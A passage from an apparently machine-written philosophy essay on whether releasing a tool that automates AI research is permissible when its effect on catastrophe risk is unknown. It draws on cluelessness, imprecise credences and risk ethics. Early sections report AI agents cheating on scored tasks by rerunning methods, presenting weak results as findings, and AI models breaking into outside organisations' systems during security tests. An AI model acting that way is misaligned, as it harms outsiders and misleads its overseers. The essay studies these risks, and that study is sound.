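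Chen and colleagues also let Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had the company's full alignment training, scores 72%. Alignment training that takes this little effort would lower the safety tax, and for the same reason it could help a developer release a stronger model sooner.

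Anthropic's models did this research and much of the checking, which included approving the agents' code, looking for cheating and grading the simulated audits. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result.

### Automated research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group led from Princeton University with members from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gave the same model a harder kind of task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for graphics processors and full web access to answer each question.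 The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like those of the human authors, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They repeatedly asked other AI systems for reviews. These reviews identified many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They spent less than half of their model budget.

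Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model running in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

The two studies suggest that automated labour is now most useful where somebody has already written a good test. If Lermen is right that capabilities research has more such tests, an experiment runner released today would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. But neither study compared the two fields directly, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) found little data on whether AI tools help safety teams more or less than other teams.

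### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). The share of work at level 4, where Claude does most of a task and a person supervises, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% by August, and no work had reached level 5.

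The index measures how much work Claude does, regardless of its purpose, so another of Anthropic's figures is more useful here. During one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research. Its share of the computing power used for AI-driven research was about 12%.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much a general tool would speed up safety research compared with other research. Suppose AI drives 30% of all research, measured by computing power, which means it drives 60% of safety research and about 28% of the rest. A tool that makes AI-driven research 10% more productive then adds 6% to the output of safety research and 2.8% to everything else, a ratio of just over two to one in favour of safety. The 30% is invented, but the ratio is the same for any figure that fits the two percentages. It is also close to the ratio in the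 last example of the previous section, where the tool helped if all protective work was technical research and did harm if only three tenths of it was.

This estimate wrongly treats computing power as a measure of research. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's own warning that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. The estimate also rests on one week at one company that says it cares about safety more than most, while a public tool would reach many others.

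Outsiders can't yet check figures like these. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that nearly all the evidence about automated AI research came from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that people find it hard to answer surveys on this subject accurately. It also argues that Anthropic overlooked the chance that AI will greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

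### Tests that did harm

Tests for dangerous behaviour can cause harm, even though most people would call them protective. In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of outside organisations while taking cybersecurity tests. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's models did this to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that OpenAI later paused some of its training. Anthropic's models were involved in similar incidents. In its assessment of those incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

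None of the five routes to harm in the previous section covers this. Running the tests hurt outsiders without making AI more capable or speeding up its release. The tests may still have made a catastrophe less likely, because they exposed a fault that the audits had missed, and Anthropic has since added tests aimed at that behaviour. If the fault had first appeared in a more powerful model, the damage could have been much worse. We know what happened to the outside organisations because they can complain, but nobody can identify a later disaster that the discovery may have prevented.

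### The safety-capabilities ratio

Much of the disagreement about interpretability came from people trading examples, and some researchers have proposed measuring the effects instead. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask anyone who claims to have made AI safer to report how much the method improves a measure of safety and how much it improves general capabilities. They say good safety research should improve the "safety-capabilities ratio", and cautious researchers should look for methods that leave capabilities roughly unchanged.

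Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this. Suppose each extra point of accuracy usually comes with one extra point of detection, and a new method raises detection by ten points and accuracy by eight. The accuracy gain would account for eight of the ten points, so only two count as progress on safety. They also show that existing methods can improve detection with little change in accuracy, so safety work does not always have to advance capabilities.

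Training on human feedback does badly on this measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can make a model more intelligent in general. They would rather train models on lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many important problems don't require such models and that the rest of the field is advancing capabilities anyway.

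Christiano could grant that his method made models more capable and still defend it, because his defence rests on the later research it made possible. A test run when a method is finished can't detect that later benefit. It would also miss later harm if a method that looked harmless at the time inspired a better architecture two years later.

The ratio is harder still to apply to research tools. It describes a single method applied to a model, while an experiment runner produces thousands of methods for people with different aims. The nearest equivalent would be to measure how much the tool speeds up safety research and other research. Chan and colleagues suggest several ways for companies to do this, including surveys that ask staff on safety teams and other teams how much AI helps them, and randomised trials that compare people and AI on both kinds of research. They think the trials would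 take much more effort than the surveys.

They also want companies to track the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A tool could help safety and capabilities research equally and still make things worse by producing code and results faster than people can check them. This has begun to happen at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck there as Claude writes more of the code. But a tool that takes over routine work could give people more time for checking.

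### Why the net effect stays out of reach

Even if the team measured perfectly how much faster every kind of research had become, how the models scored and how much checking people did, it could not calculate a net effect from those measurements alone. It would also need to know how much a faster safety project or a better score changes the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so nobody can check which measures are correlated with it. A model that learns to recognise tests can even improve its score while becoming more dangerous.

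Waiting for more evidence helps only a little. Christiano's first results came in 2017, commercial success followed about five years later, and people were still arguing about the effect afterward. An experiment runner may spread through the field in weeks, as Karpathy's did, but its effect on how superintelligent AI turns out could take many years to appear.

The greatest difficulty is that no one can compare a world that has the tool with the same world without it, as a company can when it gives a tool to half its teams and compares them with the other half. Suppose the programmers release their software, thinking it equally likely that they have lowered the chance of catastrophe to 8% or raised it to 12%. Decades later, the danger has ended without a catastrophe. That outcome had a 92% chance if the tool lowered the risk and an 88% chance if it raised it, so their credence that it lowered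 the risk should rise from 50% to about 51%. They would have to observe several hundred such worlds to tell the two cases apart with ordinary statistical confidence.

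## Does not knowing whether a tool helps or harms make it permissible to build?

If nobody can work out a tool's net effect, a defender of the team could try to turn that into a justification. People are normally free to write software and give it away, and nobody can show that this software will do more harm than good. Written out in steps, the argument from ignorance is:

1. An act is permissible unless there is an adequate reason against it.
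2. The only possible reason against releasing the tool is that the consequences would be worse than those of keeping it private.
3. Consequences are an adequate reason against an act only if somebody has grounds for thinking they would be worse overall.
4. Nobody has grounds for thinking that the consequences of releasing the tool would be worse overall.
5. Therefore, releasing the tool is permissible.

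Premise 1 is close to a definition. Premise 2 ignores any duty that doesn't depend on consequences, such as a duty not to expose people to a risk they haven't agreed to, but we can accept it for now. The difficulty of measuring a net effect supports premise 4. Premise 3, however, is false as a general rule. Someone who finds a pistol and has no idea whether it is loaded has no grounds for thinking it is, but still shouldn't point it at a friend and pull the trigger.

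The defender can answer that pulling the trigger has no comparable chance of doing good, whereas the tool may lower the chance of catastrophe by as much as it may raise it. Premise 3 might still be true of choices like that, depending on how people should weigh a possible harm against an equally large possible benefit when they don't know how likely either is. There are several rules for doing this.

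### Four rules

As before, the chance of catastrophe is 10% without the tool and either 8% or 12% with it.

The most familiar rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value. At a credence of exactly 50% that the tool will help, releasing and withholding the tool have equal expected value, so the rule permits both. But at 49%, the average chance of catastrophe after release rises to 10.04% and the rule forbids release, while at 51% the rule requires it.

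*Maximality* is a rule for people who can't settle on one credence. It permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every credence they consider reasonable. Suppose the programmers think any credence from 40% to 60% that the tool helps is reasonable. The average chance of catastrophe after release is then between 9.6% and 10.4%. Release is better than keeping the tool private at a credence of 60% and worse at 40%, so maximality permits both.

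Under a more cautious rule, called gamma-maxmin, we judge each act by the least favourable probability in the range. The worst-case danger is 10.4% if we release the tool and 10% if we keep it private, so the rule forbids release. This assumes the 10% is certain. If the danger without the tool were also uncertain, we would have to judge keeping it private by its worst case too.

Under *minimax regret*, which doesn't use probabilities, the programmers ask how much worse each act could turn out than the other. If they release a tool that does harm, or keep private one that would have helped, the chance of catastrophe is two percentage points higher than it had to be. The largest possible regret is the same for both acts, so the rule permits either.

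Three of the four rules therefore permit release in this example, where the possible harm and the possible benefit are exactly equal. That seems to favor the defender, but the table shows what happens if either the harm or the benefit is half a percentage point larger.

| Rule | 8% or 12% | 8% or 12.5% | 7.5% or 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value (credence 50%) | Either act | Keep private | Release |
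| Maximality (credence 40% to 60%) | Either act | Either act | Either act |
| Worst probability (credence 40% to 60%) | Keep private | Keep private | Keep private |
| Minimax regret | Either act | Keep private | Release |

Half a point is too small a difference for anyone to detect in a real tool. A team that relies on expected value or minimax regret would therefore need to know that its software's good and bad possibilities balance exactly. Only maximality permits building the tool because its net effect is unknown. So the argument needs either a reason to think the balance is exact or a defence of maximality.

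### Which effects cancel out

A well-known case for exact balance comes from a debate about whether anyone can judge acts by their consequences at all. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about the consequences of our acts, because they continue for centuries. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the worry by repeating a priest's story. The priest's predecessor at Passau cathedral told him that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

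Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers a smaller good deed, helping an old lady across the road. It delays both people by a few seconds, and they then delay others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay will almost certainly change which child they have. The consequences of the good deed then include everything that child does and the absence of everything the other child would have done.

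Greaves rejects the idea that such effects fade like ripples on a pond, because the number of lives affected grows with each generation. She also denies that the good and bad effects will in fact roughly cancel out. If each of 10,000 effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total will on average be about 80 units from zero, so it will probably far outweigh the one unit of good done at the crossing.

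But the effects do cancel out in expectation. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. Greaves thinks we should give the two stories equal credence, in which case they make no difference to which act has the higher expected value. She calls this harmless kind of ignorance *simple cluelessness*.

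Lenman had already objected to this kind of reasoning. The reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, under which we should give possibilities equal credence if we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you could treat red and not red as equally likely, which makes red 50% likely, or treat ten possible colours as equally likely, which makes red 10% likely. Greaves replies that this counts only against using the principle everywhere. Doctors and statisticians rely on restricted versions of it when they interpret a medical test, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop.

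Greaves contrasts the old lady with cases of *complex cluelessness*, in which we have some reasons to think one act would tend to have substantially better long-term effects, some reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh them up. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children it saves but leave out its effects on population size, which could matter more. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial, but unlike the stories about the dictator, they aren't mirror images of each other. Greaves thinks no plausible version of the principle of indifference tells us to be 50% confident whenever the arguments on two sides are inconclusive.

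To find out which kind of ignorance the team has, we can take each story about the tool's effects and swap releasing the tool with keeping it private. If the tool is released, a programmer might stay up late installing it, miss her train and meet her future husband on the next one. It is equally plausible that she would meet him on her usual train because the tool was kept private. Effects of this sort cancel out. But suppose releasing the tool lets a careless laboratory run ten times as many experiments. There is no equally plausible story in which keeping the tool private has that effect.

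The evidence about the tool's important effects points in different directions. Anthropic's figures on computing power suggest that AI-driven research favours safety, relative to other research, by about two to one. Lermen's point that capabilities research has clearer measures of success suggests the opposite. Soares's worry about lost years would apply even if Anthropic's ratio were typical. Nobody knows how many percentage points of computing power would make up for a lost month. If the programmers put the chance that the tool helps at 50%, they would be making the number up.

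*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If that is right, even helping old ladies would be harder to justify by its consequences. The reply wouldn't help the team, whose ignorance is complex on Greaves's account and no easier to deal with on the reply's.

### Having no single credence

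The team could settle on a probability that the tool will help, by whatever means it can, then calculate the expected value of building it and act on the result. Greaves describes a sceptic who thinks this is all that anyone can do, and that rational people who do it have no reason to feel uneasy. She admits that the sceptic may be right.

She proposes instead that people with this kind of evidence should have *imprecise credences*, which philosophers represent by a set of probability functions rather than a single one. The set is like a committee whose members each hold a different but reasonable view of the odds. The person has a definite opinion only where all the members agree. If the programmers' committee has members at every point from 40% to 60%, they all agree that the tool is less than 70% likely to help, but they disagree about whether it is more likely to help than to harm, so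 the programmers have no opinion on that question.

Greaves considers three rules for deciding what such a person may do. The most permissive, maximality, rules out an act only if the whole committee prefers the same alternative. The strictest rules out an act if even one member prefers an alternative. Under that rule, both releasing the tool and keeping it private are wrong, because some members prefer releasing it and others prefer keeping it private.

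On the third view, an act is definitely permissible if it is permissible under every member, and definitely wrong if it is wrong under every member. Otherwise, there is no definite answer. Greaves finds this view the most promising because it explains why such choices feel worse than picking between two equally good options. Buridan's ass starves because it can't choose between two identical bales of hay. Most of us would just take one, but someone who is clueless about a serious matter doesn't feel free to pick arbitrarily.

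The defender needs the most permissive of these views to be right. If the third is right, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the programmers may release their software, and the defender needs it to be definitely true.

Mogensen defends maximality on the grounds that it requires a preference only where a person's beliefs support one. He also thinks its rivals have worse faults. The worst-probability rule, for instance, requires people to act as if the most pessimistic reasonable estimate were correct, and he thinks this much pessimism may be permissible but surely isn't required. The rule can also require someone to prefer one act now even though they would prefer the other whatever they learned next, and it can require them to pay to avoid free information.

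One fault of maximality is that it can let a team pass up a guaranteed improvement through a series of choices, each of which it permits. The following example adapts a problem about two bets from the philosopher Adam Elga, which Mogensen discusses. Suppose a team has an experiment runner that would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7% if alignment depends mostly on experiments, and raise it to 12% if alignment depends mostly on theory. The team also has a proof tool with these two effects swapped. The programmers think any credence from 30% to 70% in "mostly experiments" is reasonable, so the average chance of catastrophe with either tool alone runs from 8.5% to 10.5%. If they consider the tools one at a time, maximality permits them to turn down both. But if the effects add up, releasing both tools would lower the chance to 9% whichever view of alignment is right.

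Whether an act is permissible also depends on the alternatives. Mogensen warns that an act may be permissible in a choice between two charities but not once a third is added. Suppose that instead of its general experiment runner, the team could release a set of tests for deception that would lower the chance of catastrophe to 9.5%. With the general tool, the average chance ranges from 9.6% to 10.4%, so the tests are better on every credence the programmers consider reasonable. Under maximality, the team may not then release the general tool instead or do nothing. Releasing the general tool is permissible only if the team has no clearly better alternative, and many teams probably do have one, such as a version of the tool without its most dangerous feature.

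Maximality also has surprising results for charitable giving. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience, such as a day as Batman's assistant. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that someone with our evidence who follows maximality and cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the malaria charity. His reason is that the charity's long-term effects, including tiny changes in the chance of human extinction, matter far more than its direct ones, and we have little idea whether those long-term effects are good or bad.

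Mogensen is inclined to think that the usual ranking of the charities is right, but he doesn't know of a convincing decision theory that supports it without understating our ignorance. He claims only that we can't rule out maximality, which would permit building the tool. Someone defending the tool needs a stronger claim than that, because building it might raise the chance of human extinction.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

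So far the programmers have known what might happen, even if they couldn't say how likely it was. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we are more ignorant than that because we can't list the relevant possibilities, a condition he calls *unawareness*. For example, before anyone had thought that safety work could make careful laboratories lose a race to careless ones, a team would have had no credence at all in that possibility.

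DiGiovanni's method is to list the possibilities we have thought of and add a catch-all for everything else. We then break each item into more specific scenarios, give each scenario a value, and use a set of probability distributions over the scenarios because we can't justify a single distribution. As in maximality, we should think one act better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. DiGiovanni expects the distributions to disagree about almost any large choice.

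One reason is that we tend to think of possibilities that interest us or that the people around us discuss, not a random sample. People who build AI tools will probably find it easier to think of ways tools help, but people who worry about AI may be unusually good at thinking of disasters. If our list is biased, the possibilities missing from it will be better or worse overall than those on it, and we don't know which.

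In a 2026 post, *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, DiGiovanni divides the argument into three premises. First, to prefer one act because of its consequences, we need to argue that it has higher expected value in some broad sense, not just that it seems like a good idea. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't argue that the value is higher, lower or equal. Third, our understanding is that coarse.

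DiGiovanni's worked example is research on *AI control*, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are unaligned. He divides the long-term future into four possibilities: a rogue AI fixes its values permanently, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. For each possibility he multiplies the change in its probability by its value, then adds up the four results. The values are on a scale that puts a rogue AI's future between 0 and 1. In one version of the calculation, the research has these effects:

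| Future | Change in probability | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0.0000 |

The total is +0.0058, so the research does good. Now suppose the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because they are stubborn about philosophy and settle on poor values too soon. Its product falls from 0.0200 to 0.0020, the total falls to −0.0122, and the same research does harm.

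All these inputs are DiGiovanni's own, and he calls them wild guesses. The harmful version values a future run by benevolent humans below one run by a rogue AI, but the negative total doesn't depend on that ranking. The total is negative whenever the humans' future is worth less than 1.42, about twice the 0.7 assigned to the rogue AI's, because only half of the probability taken away from the rogue AI goes to benevolent humans. Almost all the rest goes to other futures worth nothing. To reject the result, a critic would have to dispute where the probability goes or the 0.7, not just argue that a future run by benevolent humans is better than one run by a rogue AI.

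In another version of the calculation, the research unintentionally raises the chance of a rogue AI's future by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by the same amount, and the chance of the "anything else" futures falls to match. This changes the total from +0.0005 to −0.0045. This version is closer to the team's problem, since the programmers don't know whether their tool will raise or lower the danger.

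The version with a disappointing human future goes further than the team's case, where we assumed that every catastrophe is equally bad and that nothing else is at stake. If DiGiovanni is right, even proof that the tool lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8% wouldn't show that releasing it is better overall, because we don't know enough about the value of the futures it makes more likely. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt his approach. In 2021, Greaves herself and the philosopher William MacAskill thought that no reasonable set of probabilities would make the expected benefit of work on AI risk as low as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

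### Whether trying beats not trying

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a common-sense answer to a similar worry about safety research years before this debate. He imagined two equally skilled teams who have an hour to study the rules of a new board game. One team reads the rulebook and plans, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The planners get no feedback, and some of their ideas may be bad, but Byrnes would still bet on them. He thought that people who think about what could go wrong with AI should likewise do better, on average, than people who don't.

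DiGiovanni doesn't accept that doing what seems sensible must work better than chance. He thinks our evidence about the long-term effects of our acts is extremely weak, and that people have often discovered a consideration that reversed their view of a whole project. In one of his examples, animal welfare campaigners persuade people to eat less beef, but those people may then eat more chicken, which takes far more animals to provide the same amount of meat. A critic replied that activists had been discussing this problem since at least 2007, so anyone who missed it had misjudged a known risk.

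Byrnes's answer helps the programmers less than it helps most safety researchers, because the planners in his game keep their plans to themselves, while the programmers propose to give theirs to both teams. Byrnes thought that worries about cluelessness are serious when there are convincing stories about both harm and benefit. He recommended going ahead with a project if its direct effect is clearly good and the only worry is that the world is complicated. A general experiment runner doesn't meet those conditions, since the story that it would help careless laboratories is as specific as the story that it would help safety researchers. One of his own examples, a study of what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI's memory, probably does meet them.

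### Whether the argument proves too much

The argument from unawareness drew many more critics in August 2026, when the EA Forum held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* for replies to DiGiovanni. The forum is a site for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that 76 essays competed for prizes and that the philosopher Elliott Thornley won first place. The judges withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 and reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the essays failed, because two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

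One entrant argued that if unawareness stops us from judging large projects, it should also stop us from eating a sandwich. We can't list everything that might happen when we eat one, and we can't put a limit on the danger from possibilities we haven't thought of, because we know nothing about them. DiGiovanni thinks we can, because we understand well enough what sandwiches do to people and have eaten a great many safely. Some imprecision remains, but not enough to change what we should do.

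The entrant replied that the difference is only one of degree. Skilled forecasters do better than chance on questions about wars and elections, even though they can't list every possibility either. DiGiovanni points out that we have no direct evidence that anyone can forecast the distant future. The entrant answered that we also have no direct evidence, before 2027 arrives, that anyone can forecast 2027, yet we still trust forecasters who did well in earlier years. Another essay accepted that we can trust our best guess in some choices and not in others, but objected that nobody can say where the line is.

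Greaves anticipated part of this. She noticed that choosing a job, having children and giving up caffeine all have the structure of complex cluelessness, since there are good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Yet most of us make these choices without much distress. She concluded that either the distress about charity is misplaced or her three conditions for complex cluelessness don't fully explain it.

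A blurred line doesn't mean that every case is borderline. The programmers can predict who will download the tool about as well as forecasters predict elections, and they can check their predictions within months. We trust forecasters' predictions about 2027 because we could check their predictions about 2025, but the programmers have no such record for the last step, predicting how faster research will change the chance of catastrophe. The sandwich objection therefore works against the claim that we are clueless about everything, but it doesn't remove the ignorance described in premise 4.

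### Whether unknown effects cancel out

The same entrant proposed treating everything we don't know as balanced. In the entrant's example, Alice asks which of two hidden piles of objects is heavier. There are weak reasons for each answer: she is right-handed, so she may have put more on the right, but she reads from left to right, so she may have started on the left. The entrant admits that the piles almost certainly differ in weight but sees nothing wrong with expecting them to balance on average. If the programmers could treat unknown effects this way, they would be back at a credence of 50% and could release the tool on expected-value grounds.

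DiGiovanni answers in his 2026 summary that not knowing whether the unknown effects help or harm on balance is different from knowing that they are symmetric. Discovering a new way that tools do harm should also change our view of the effects we haven't discovered, which breaks the symmetry by an unknown amount.

DiGiovanni also uses an example to show what it means to have no single credence. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose you have thought hard about a pause and can't say whether it would reduce the danger, and then the number of signatures rises to 40,000. This is slight evidence in favour of a pause. If your credence had been exactly 50%, it should now be above 50%, and you should support a pause. DiGiovanni thinks that if your earlier evidence left you with no idea, evidence this slight should arguably not change that. This follows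 from imprecise credences, and he doesn't offer it as an argument for them. The entrant doesn't share this intuition and would count the extra signatures as a small reason to support a pause.

The team faces the same question about whether one more request for the tool from a safety researcher should settle the matter. On the balanced view it should. If the request raises the programmers' credence from 50% to 50.1%, the average chance of catastrophe after release falls to 9.996%, and maximizing expected value requires them to release. That sounds absurd for a decision this important, though a defender of precise credences can consistently reply that choosing wrongly would hardly matter, because the difference is only 0.004 percentage points. Even so, the balanced view permits the team to choose either act only until such a request arrives.

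### The mirror image

Suppose maximality is correct, the programmers' reasonable credences fall on both sides of 50%, and they have no clearly better third option. Then premise 3 is true of this choice, and the consequences don't count decisively against releasing the tool. But the same argument applies to keeping the tool private. Nobody has grounds for thinking that would have worse consequences overall, so it is permissible too. At most, then, not knowing the tool's net effect removes the objection to releasing it based on consequences, but it also removes any reason of that kind for releasing it.

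The programmers may still have other reasons to build the tool, such as enjoying the work, needing the salary or wanting to save other researchers some tedious labour. In ordinary life those reasons would be enough. Someone who believes that a risk of irreversible disaster calls for special precaution won't think they are enough here, and will therefore reject maximality.

The programmers also can't make release permissible by choosing to stay ignorant. A team that has never asked who wants its software may think any credence from 10% to 90% is reasonable. If a week of phone calls would narrow that range to between 20% and 40%, release would have the lower expected value on every remaining credence, and maximality would forbid it. The argument from ignorance about the tool doesn't justify choosing not to make the calls.

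Funders are in a harder position than programmers. A foundation that pays for an experiment runner because it wants to prevent a catastrophe needs a reason to expect the tool to help, and not knowing the tool's net effect isn't one. The same is true of a team that advertises its tool as a contribution to AI safety. The team should stop making that claim unless it has good evidence, in which case it isn't ignorant of the net effect and should defend the evidence against people who think the tool is dangerous.

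## May builders expose others to an unknown risk without their agreement?

Even if consequences give the team no reason against releasing its experiment runner, people who will never use it can still object that its release could change their risk of catastrophe without their agreement. The argument from ignorance excludes this objection because, under its second premise, only bad consequences can count against release.

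### Which risks need permission

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Most of us think he has wronged her anyway, so it seems that exposing someone to a chance of harm can be enough to wrong them.

The philosophers Robert Nozick and Judith Jarvis Thomson saw that this thought is hard to turn into a rule. If everyone has a right not to be exposed to any risk, almost every action would be forbidden. Unruh (2020) points out in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* that drivers could hit someone, gas ovens could explode and cooks could poison their guests. Asking first wouldn't solve the problem, because a driver would need the agreement of everybody along the road, and a single refusal would rule out the trip.

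Unruh thinks some of these risks are permissible because our bodies and possessions belong to us, and they would hardly be ours if we could use them only in ways that were certain to harm nobody. She therefore thinks people may impose a risk if the expected harm is small and a ban on acts of that kind would seriously restrict their lives. Dropping stones from a balcony is not permissible on this view, because even someone who enjoys it would lose little by giving it up.

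A ban on sharing tools that automate AI research would restrict programmers much less than a ban on sharing any software that a stranger might misuse, and the expected harm from such tools may not be small. If a tool raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the extra danger to each person is tiny, but about eight billion people face it, so the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the tool instead lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and the team doesn't know which effect its tool would have.

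### A fair system of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden when the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed. Road traffic can meet this standard. A pedestrian faces danger from other people's cars, but she may drive too, and she gets food and reaches hospital by road. Her neighbours don't need her agreement for each trip they make. A factory that pollutes a river and shares none of its profits with the people downstream does not meet the standard.

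A later method for examining such cases, set out in Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), starts by identifying who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides. One person can have several of these roles, and some combinations are more troubling than others. The programmers have all three, since they face the same catastrophe as everyone else, enjoy the work and may gain a reputation from it, and decide whether to release the tool. Safety researchers who use the tool bear the risk and benefit from it, but don't decide whether it is released. A farmer who never uses AI also bears the risk without deciding, and she benefits only if the tool reduces the danger.

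The team can't show that the system is in the farmer's interest, whether we judge AI research as a whole or only the practice of sharing research tools freely. A defender of the team can point out that AI research as a whole may bring her better medicines and cheaper goods. But in our example it also exposes her to a 10% chance of catastrophe, and people disagree about whether the benefits are worth that risk. If we judge only the sharing of tools, we need to know whether such tools raise or lower the danger, and the team doesn't know. Traffic is also fairer than AI research in one way, because the pedestrian can become a driver, while the farmer has no similar power over AI developers.

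Getting everybody's consent isn't realistic, because it would give each of eight billion people a veto, even over a tool that would save their lives. Nor did anyone consent to the 10% danger that remains if the programmers do nothing. If the tool would have lowered that danger to 8%, people who die because the team kept it private were also harmed by a decision they had no say in. Hansson's standard doesn't give everyone a veto, and the team could come closer to meeting that standard by giving people outside AI research a real part in the decision, for instance through an independent panel with the power to block the tool.

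### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the release. They compare people's complaints one at a time and don't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's serious loss. They disagree about whether complaints about uncertain outcomes should be considered before or after people learn who has lost.

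Suppose a vaccine would spare each of a million people a week of fever but give each an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. Everyone might reasonably want it beforehand. Yet there is a 63% chance that it would kill at least one person, whose complaint would be much stronger than anyone's about a week in bed. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging such policies by each person's prospects beforehand, which is the *ex ante* view. On the *ex post* view, we should consider the complaints of the people who are eventually harmed.

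Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the first view has consequences contractualists should find hard to accept, and recommends the second. An example from the philosopher Frances Kamm shows how the first view can go wrong. A community considers buying an AI-controlled ambulance that will not brake for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more than one patient on board to die. The ambulance raises everyone's chance of survival, because each person is more likely to be one of the patients than the pedestrian. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) still think in *The paralysis argument* that it would be wrong to run the service.

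*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another objection to the ex ante view, arguing that it cannot explain why we should compensate the victims of risky but useful activities. Compensation makes many ordinary risks easier to defend, but the team can't offer it for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

The two views differ less over extinction than over vaccines. The vaccine's risks are independent, so each person is almost certainly safe even though somebody will probably die. Extinction kills everybody or nobody. If the tool raises its chance by two percentage points, each person's chance of dying rises by two points, and so does the chance that anyone dies this way. So both views depend on whether the tool raises or lowers the same probability. The views differ more over smaller harms. If the tool is almost certain to help a criminal ruin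 somebody, but each person's chance of being that victim is very small, the ex post view will be much less favourable to release.

Frick's view therefore requires a probability that the programmers don't have. Their reasonable credences fall on both sides of 50%, so they can't say whether anyone's prospects have improved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the failure rate of a familiar machine part, which engineers know from long experience, with experts' estimates for a new kind of part. The programmers' estimate is much less reliable than those experts' estimates, because there is no record from earlier tools to start from.

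The farmer has even less reason to rely on it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson points out that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the main part of the risk. The programmers might sincerely report a 55% credence that their tool will help, but she could reasonably reply that most people who build something think it will help.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third view, that the strength of a complaint depends on the objective chance of harm, whatever the builder's evidence suggests. If the true chance of catastrophe after release is 12%, everyone has a complaint against the release, and if it is 8%, everyone has a complaint against keeping the tool private. On this view the question has an answer, but the programmers can't discover it in time to use it.

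### Harm through other people's choices

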